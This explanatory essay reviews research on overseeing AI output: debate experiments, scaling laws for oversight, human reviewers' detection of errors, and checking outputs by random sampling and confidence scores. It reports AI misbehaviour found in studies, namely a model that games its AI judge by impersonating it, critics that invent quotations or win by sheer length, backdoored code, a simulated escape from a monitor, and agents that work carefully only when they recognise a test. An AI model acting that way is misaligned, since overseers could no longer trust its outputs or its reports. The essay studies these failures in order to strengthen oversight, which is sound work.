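Whether debate helps in an experiment depends on what the judge can see and what the researchers compare debate with. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used tasks where the judge could see everything and found small gains or none. Elasky and colleagues note that some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from the judge checking their arguments. Also in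 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points.

The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which researchers assign one model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. This is much harder to beat because a strong model is usually right, so a judge can do well by agreeing with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping human judges and found no overall advantage. It also reports that no oversight method was known to have beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

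Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few non-experts know, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, giving each side three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

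| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable, since 57.6% is not far above guessing. The debate group had also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Confident judgments were more often correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but just over a quarter of the judgments remained.

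A debater can also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Tactics such as jargon, padding and subtle fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers had selected debates in which these tactics swayed at least one AI judge, so the average attempt may have a smaller effect.

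The clearest evidence about when criticism helps AI judges comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model solved the problem and also acted as the critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, and the weaker model judged. Compared with open consultancy, this form of debate improved three pairs' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The judges' *f* fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers.

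The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic joined, the judges also checked less themselves, and summarised the critic's objection as an opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and a developer can test it easily. In the successful pairs, a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

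### Training against a critic

A judge's mistakes matter more when a model trains on its verdicts, because the model learns to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only for evaluation.

Without a critic, the model's scores from the judge kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. When the same model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is modest, but avoiding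 the later decline matters more when there is no answer key, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations. Letting the first model reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly its level with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where there is no objective answer.

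### Rating the overseer and the overseen

These experiments each use a few models, so they can't show how oversight changes as the gap between judge and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseen model's rating in a game is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer's expected share of wins is

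1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of games. At 400 points below, it wins 9%, and at 800 points below, 1%.

Engels and colleagues had many models play four games, and gave each model one rating as the overseer and another as its opponent:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- **Debate:** a judge picks the correct side.
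- **Backdoor Code:** an inspector looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and another model narrates what happens.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the defender, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker models'.

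A weak overseer could also supervise a very strong model in stages, by checking a slightly stronger model that then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues estimated how often this would work with the best number of stages when the strongest model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Their estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who flips a coin gets 50%. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

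These figures come from lines fitted to games between single pairs of models, and nobody ran the full chains. Researchers had told the opposing models to deceive, and an AI that can describe an escape to a narrator may not be able to carry one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. We therefore can't use the estimates as the chance that oversight of a real AI system will fail. The more lasting result is that oversight gets worse, even with a constant gap in general ability, if each new generation gains more skill at deceiving than its overseers gain at detecting.

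### A margin or a moving limit

In theory, debate lets a judge keep up with a stronger model, because doubling the length of a calculation adds only one bit to what the judge has to read. In experiments so far, debate has helped judges somewhat. People went from doing worse than chance to doing slightly better than chance, some AI judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and a model needed more training before it learned to fool a weak judge.

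That margin may change, because the critic can improve along with the model it criticises. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models became better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of work. If a critic claims that two coupons produce a negative price, the judge needs no more skill to test the claim when the model is very advanced than when it is simple. But if the critic claims that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption, the judge has to decide whether the assumption is sound, and a stronger model may argue either side more convincingly.

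A developer who remeasures *f* after adopting a stronger model should therefore also test the critic and how the judge responds to it. If the critic is no longer better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or if the judge repeats the critic's objections without checking them, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help.

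## What human reviewers catch and miss

A judge still has to settle the last question in a debate, and when the stakes are high that judge is often a person. People also decide whether to merge code that has passed its tests, and whether a formal statement matches the claim in a paper. The protection they add depends on how well they can tell good work from bad and how readily they object. *Signal detection theory*, a standard way to analyse tasks such as finding tumours on scans, measures the two separately.

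Suppose that every output leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct work looks odd and some wrong work looks fine. The reviewer objects whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. The reviewer's skill, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones, in standard deviations:

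*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. The two shares are 1 − *f* and 1 − *t*.

In an example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), reviewers reject 5% of correct work and catch 50% of errors, which gives a *d′* of 1.645. If the same reviewers object more readily and reject 20% of correct work, they catch 78.9% of errors with no gain in skill. The table applies this *d′* to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

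| Share of correct work rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 75 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 20% | 79 | 21 | 180 |
| 50% | 95 | 5 | 450 |

A manager who knows only that one reviewer catches 79% of errors and another catches 50% therefore can't tell which is better at the job. Strictness does vary in practice. For example, the maintainers in METR's study rejected some human patches that their projects had already merged.

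### Why rare errors get through

A sensible reviewer objects less readily as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer with the same *d′* of 1.645 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally. If half of the outputs are wrong, a reviewer using the best threshold catches 79% of the errors. If one in ten is wrong, the best threshold is stricter and the reviewer catches 30%, and if one in a hundred is wrong, only about 2%. Nearly every objection would be a false alarm in that last case if the reviewer kept the first threshold, so the reviewer makes fewer mistakes by approving almost everything.

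In this example, better AI still leaves fewer errors after review, but the reviewer also removes fewer. If one in ten of 1,000 outputs is wrong, the reviewer removes 30 errors and about 70 get through. If one in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer removes less than one and about 10 get through.

This happens even when reviewers are alert and careful. A reviewer can avoid it by treating missed errors as much worse than false alarms. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer who faces one error in a hundred should go back to the threshold that catches 79% of errors. That threshold produces about 25 false alarms for every error found, and few people would keep using it for long.

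In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, compares checking AI output to airport security. Inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they readily conclude that rare threats aren't there. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses how to govern AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, concludes that more accurate output can be harder to verify because its errors are rarer.

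The remaining errors may also be harder to see, which lowers *d′* itself. Feigh cites research showing that people find text more credible when it is easy to read. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes how AI models overstate a published result or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who graded AI-written proofs repeatedly complained that the models handled the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. A reader who takes detail as a sign of care will trust these proofs most.

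### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Reviewers often see an AI system's answer before forming their own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. According to Gan and Gan's summary of a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people using an imperfect aid miss problems it doesn't flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

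The clearest experimental estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
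|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. This shows that people who can do a task well may stop doing it themselves once they have seen a plausible answer. The figures don't show how often doctors would correct a real tool, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, although the radiologists believed they did, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which is a high rate.

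Other medical studies found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without advice. (The tenfold figure must refer to odds, unless fewer than one decision in ten was correct without the advice.) It adds that users defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, so the mistakes that are hardest to notice also get the least scrutiny.

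Whether advice helps also depends on the skill of the person receiving it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly helped less experienced physicians but did not help specialists. Less experienced physicians are also the most likely to rely on such a tool and the least able to check it, and they lost much of their gain when the model's answers were biased.

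People can also err by ignoring good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which physicians with access to GPT-4 diagnosed written cases no better than those with ordinary resources, although the model performed well by itself. Simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical helps them reject wrong advice but also makes them reject more good advice.

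An AI's explanations give the reviewer something to check, but *Cognitive reshaping* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Feigh cites a study in which seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Reviewers could instead write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from influencing theirs, but they have to do the whole task themselves and lose most of the time the AI would have saved.

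### Paying people to stay alert

Even a reviewer who knows about these effects needs a reason to keep checking. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes an argument by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Checking a report costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort, and the employer can't see whether the reviewer did it. The employer pays a fee for every report that causes no trouble later, and nothing for one with an error in it. A reviewer who checks catches every error and always earns the fee. A reviewer who approves everything unread also earns it, except when the AI made a mistake. Checking pays only if

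fee × share of reports with an error ≥ $5

If checking a report takes $5 of work and 10% of reports contain an error, the fee must be at least $50. The minimum rises to $500 if 1% contain an error, and to $5,000 if 0.1% do.

The employer could instead pay a bonus for each error found, which would average only $5 a report. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would typically read about a thousand reports before earning anything, and would be tempted to invent errors. Bastani and Cachon argue that a rational firm may prefer to delay adopting the better AI, use it without supervision and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know where to look.

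*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a similar result for people who label data with AI help: paying them for accuracy stops motivating effort as the AI improves. It proposes "sentinel" audits and proves that they keep human effort above zero at a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes. Planted errors would have that effect in the example. If the employer puts a known error into 5% of the reports, a reviewer who skips the work always has at least a 5% chance of losing the fee, so the fee never has to exceed $100.

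All of these results come from mathematical models of self-interested workers. Real reviewers also care about their patients, customers and reputations, which should make vigilance easier to sustain than the models imply. But the basic tendency they predict has some empirical support. Feigh refers to a study from two decades ago in which people working with automated decision systems gradually became less vigilant when the automation usually performed well. Even motivated reviewers can approve more harmful applications when volume grows. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

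### Skill that fades without practice

A reviewer who stays alert can still lose the ability to recognise a mistake. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle emergencies, which she called an irony of automation. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this concern into a model of how skill changes over time. In the model, people's skill in the next period is what they retain of today's skill plus what they gain from practice and training, and their organisation decides how much practice to pay for.

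In Gan and Gan's model, a better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in that skill. They compare three imaginary organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has gone a long time without interruptions and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
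|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice. Its managers choose this even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full harm of every missed error. Over the long run the organisation misses 8.8% of errors on average, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The strongest checker is therefore a bad choice for anyone who needs a minimum level of detection at all times, for example because an attacker could wait for the checker to fail.

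Retraining after a failure may come too late. If staff lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs to avoid falling short before the training helps. While it waits, it can also object to outputs more readily. The organisation with the strongest checker could raise its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% when that checker first fails, by letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20%.

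The percentages in the table are simulated, and the model's periods don't correspond to any particular length of time. The observed evidence comes from medicine and aviation. In a study at several centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in effort or patient mix could explain part of this drop of about a fifth. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Gan and Gan say that none of this evidence isolates their mechanism. They propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing each team without it.

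Some industries already require practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but three years later its auditor found that the regulator couldn't readily determine how often pilots flew manually.

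### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure how much a reviewer misses, someone has to know where the errors are. Natural errors are often too rare for this, so Gan and Gan recommend *seeded errors*, which are mistakes that the tester plants in already verified work. In AI-written research, these could be a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that leaked into the training data. The idea comes partly from software. DeMillo and Lipton, the critics of formal verification, co-wrote a 1978 paper on planting faults in programs to see whether the tests would detect them.

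The tester also needs correct cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the *d′* of reviewers who catch 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.25. With that much uncertainty, the test can't distinguish them from reviewers who catch about 31% or 69%. Increasing the correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

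Gan and Gan suggest testing people with the automated checker and without it, then scoring the checker by itself on the same cases. When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their *d′* values add up. In their example, people alone have a *d′* of 1.645 and the checker has 2.5, so together they should reach

√(1.645² + 2.5²) = 2.99

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewers alone catch 50% of errors, the checker alone catches 80%, and the two together should catch 91%. If reviewers using the checker catch only about 80%, they are probably repeating its verdicts, or their judgment adds no information to the checker's. Repeating the tests every few months shows how fast reviewers' unaided skill fades. A fall in the checker's score can show that it has stopped working well on new kinds of material.

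Seeded errors measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant, but a strong AI model may make other kinds. Also, errors are common in a test where half of the cases are wrong, so reviewers will object more readily than they do in ordinary work. Calculating *d′* helps with this second problem because it separates reviewers' skill from their threshold for objecting. The tester can then use *d′* and the share of correct work that reviewers reject on a normal day to estimate how often they catch errors in ordinary work.

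### Thirty referees for ten problems

Reviewing research mathematics carefully takes a lot of work, because a mistake may be anywhere in a long argument. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems that people have solved but not published. The first round, in early 2026, had no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. They then introduced referees, like those at a mathematics journal.

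In First Proof's third round, five AI systems each had 24 hours to solve ten problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 experts reviewed the solutions double-blind and scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately. They met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scoring rules. Two or three referees graded each solution for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. One system declined half of the problems, so the referees had about 45 solutions to grade and between 90 and 135 reports to write.

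First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic system that makes many calls to several AI models, solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. MerLean, another system based on Astra, solved four. Anthropic's Siege solved three of the five it attempted, and Humanize, which runs on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce, and experts had to write 20 to 30 reports to establish which seven were right. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and they gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average scores for exposition.

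In the second round, in June, the organisers had to send invitations several times to find three specialists for each problem. Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor errors from major ones, so the organisers told them to count an error as minor if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and nobody would need to review the correction.

Referees sometimes disagreed. On one solution to the first problem, one referee asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand, while another considered the solution essentially flawless, even though its overview of the strategy was "at best misleading". Both thought the mathematics was correct. The referees were unanimous on many of the failed proofs. All three who read one proof about a randomly disturbed equation recommended rejecting it. The proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds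 only *almost* everywhere, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate. Judging whether a proof works seems to leave less room for opinion than scoring research proposals, since the safety researchers who scored proposals in *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

Agreement between referees doesn't prove them right, since they could all have missed the same subtle gap. The organisers told them to reach their own judgments, but they could ask each other mathematical questions. Planting errors in some proofs would give an estimate of how often referees miss a flaw, but it would also make more work for people who are already hard to recruit.

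Grading can take less work once somebody has published the answers. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own system on the same ten problems and had a second language model compare the results with the published solutions. It describes those grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so like an answer key, they can miss a flawed proof of a correct result.

### Knowing when to stop checking

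Most people who check AI output work alone. Feigh calls the time and mental energy that checking takes the *verification burden*. The worker remains responsible for a result that somebody or something else produced, which the engineer David Woods described in 1985 as a double bind. Checking can also be discouraging, because a careful check may find no errors. A worker who does find an error has to correct it and check again, and people are less likely to fix a mistake when the fix takes more effort.

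The burden of checking can cancel out the time that AI saves. Feigh cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The AI tools in that trial are now well out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current ones, but developers who misjudge their own speed this badly are also likely to underestimate how long checking takes. Feigh also cites gains from AI in office work, and concludes that research has not found a universal verification "tax".

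Her most useful observation is that people checking a report can't tell when they have finished, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Writers, by contrast, generally know when a report is good enough.

Probability can help a worker decide how many times to read a report for errors. Suppose the report has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and each reading catches half of such errors. The chance of an error is 5.3% after one reading that finds nothing, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three. If a reading costs $50 of the worker's time and an undetected error would cost $2,000, the first reading reduces the expected loss by $100, the second by about $53 and the third by about $27, so the worker should stop after two. In practice, the second reading will often catch less than half of the remaining errors because the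 same person tends to overlook the same things, so a different reader or a different kind of check may be worth more.

Workers can rarely estimate how many errors they catch when they check a report. An employer can measure this by planting errors, then decide how much checking each kind of report needs and give workers time to do it.

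## Sampling outputs and choosing which to check

An employer who receives 10,000 AI-written reports a month may have time to check only a few hundred. If those are chosen at random, the employer can still estimate how many of the others are wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share *e* of the reports is wrong. Each random check has a chance of 1 − *e* of landing on a correct report, so the chance that *n* checks find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *e*, set this chance to 5%:

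(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, 300 clean checks support the claim that fewer than 1% of the reports are wrong, because if 1% or more were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. The total number of reports hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A claim ten times stricter needs ten times as many checks, so supporting an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks.

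The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. For a reviewer with a false acceptance rate of *f*, the limit rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *f*)). A reviewer who misses half of all errors therefore needs 600 clean checks to support "below 1%". The employer can estimate *f* by planting known errors and measuring the share that the reviewer misses.

### Passing or failing a batch

*Acceptance sampling* uses a random sample to decide whether to accept a whole batch. A simple plan is to check 50 outputs and pass the batch if none is wrong. The last column of the table assumes that the employer checks every output in a failed batch and corrects the errors.

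| Outputs that are wrong | Chance that the batch passes | Average errors left per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10 |
| 1% | 61% | 61 |
| 2% | 36% | 73 |
| 5% | 8% | 38 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5 |

A batch with 1% errors passes more often than not, so the plan is too weak for anyone who needs a rate below 1% in every batch. But if the employer fully checks failed batches, no more than about 73 errors per 10,000 remain on average, whatever the AI's error rate. At a 5% error rate, though, 92% of batches fail and need a full check, so the plan saves much work only if the AI is already reliable.

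### What random checks miss

A random sample is unlikely to catch a rare disaster unless the sample is very large. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's data in one of every 100,000 tasks. A company that runs a million tasks a year will have about ten deletions, but a random sample of 300 tasks has only a 0.3% chance of including one. By the rule of three, the company would need to check 300,000 tasks and find no deletions to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

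The result also applies only to the mix of tasks that the sample came from. If an AI makes errors in 0.5% of routine reports and 10% of difficult ones, and a tenth of the reports are difficult, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If difficult reports later grow to half of the total because people trust the AI more, the overall rate rises to 5.25% without any change in the AI. The employer can sample each kind of report separately, but supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1% for each of twenty kinds takes 6,000 checks that find no errors.

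A third difficulty arises if the producer can tell which outputs someone will check. An AI agent that works carefully only when it recognises a test can pass its tests and still do careless work elsewhere. Choosing the sample at random after the work is finished prevents this, because the agent can't know which outputs the employer will pick. If the tests are run in a separate environment instead, the agent may recognise them.

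### Asking the model how sure it is

Random checks are also an inefficient way to find errors. If 1% of reports are wrong, 300 checks find about three. To find more with the same number of checks, the employer needs some sign of which reports are likely to be wrong, and the easiest to get is the model's own confidence.

A model is *calibrated* if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration alone isn't enough for choosing which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. For that, the model has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.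 *AUROC* measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A good ranking of answers by confidence can save a lot of checking. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined seven easily computed signals, including the length of an answer and how far repeated answers agreed, into a confidence score with an AUROC of 83%. In a test on 100 answers, 62 were right, including 47 of the 50 with the highest scores. Someone who checked only the other 50 would find 35 of the 38 errors, compared with about 19 for a random choice of 50. The sample is small, and building the score required answers of known correctness.

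Confidence that a model simply states is less dependable. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They used the *Brier score*, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser.

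That comparison is a little harsh, since a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.24 if its confidence is always 60%. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 any model can get by always giving 50% as its confidence, so a user would have done better to ignore its stated confidence.

Other models' confidence is almost useless for choosing which answers to check. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model running on Apple devices claimed about 99% confidence on average, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 53% on factual questions and 52% on mathematics. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, and for five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. This is one narrow task, but it shows that sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer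 can be worse than choosing at random.

Buyers can rarely look up how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another signal is how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this agreement with stated confidence for three open models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC.

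| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 71% | 74% | 69% |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| Agreement, eight answers | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| Both signals, two answers | 84% | 80% | 75% |

Using both signals with two answers worked better than using either signal alone with eight, and took about a quarter of the compute. Law was the hardest subject, with an AUROC of only 68% even using both signals and eight answers.

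Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor reason to skip a check altogether. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, but 48% of these answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys. But in a smaller test of 48 questions, 36% of the answers that met the same 80% threshold were also wrong for the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

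Reasoning before answering may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the chance rose from 14% to 26%. Reasoning also reduced the number of wrong answers, so this doesn't mean users should turn it off, but the remaining errors are more likely to look like a consensus.

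Althoubi also found that one confidence signal reversed when the models reasoned. They tended to assign a higher probability to right answers without reasoning, but to wrong answers with it. An employer should therefore remeasure a signal after changing how a model runs, and keep checking a random sample of the confident answers.

Agreement is more useful for deciding how much computing to use. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as the answers agreed would have cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

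### Declining to answer

A model can also *abstain*, or decline to answer when it isn't sure. Most tests discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

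When the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to invent an answer than to give the right one. Results have since improved a lot. Artificial Analysis now gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67, which means it answered about 12% of questions wrong and declined the other 9%. In an earlier version of the results, its predecessor Fable 5.1 answered 67% right and 24% wrong, and also declined 9%.

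Most of the improvement therefore came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 also declined to answer 43% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 27% for Fable 5.1, but it still gave wrong answers to more than half of them.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal* methods use a confidence score to decide when a system should abstain, and guarantee a limit on its errors. Suppose a company wants at most a 5% chance that its system gives a wrong answer to the next question:

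1. It runs the system on 999 questions with known answers.
2. It raises the confidence threshold until at most 49 wrong answers would get through.
3. It lets the system answer a new question only if its confidence reaches the threshold.

Including the new question, there are 1,000 questions, and the system can give wrong answers to at most 50 of them. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of those 50, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, although the system will then decline many questions it could have answered.

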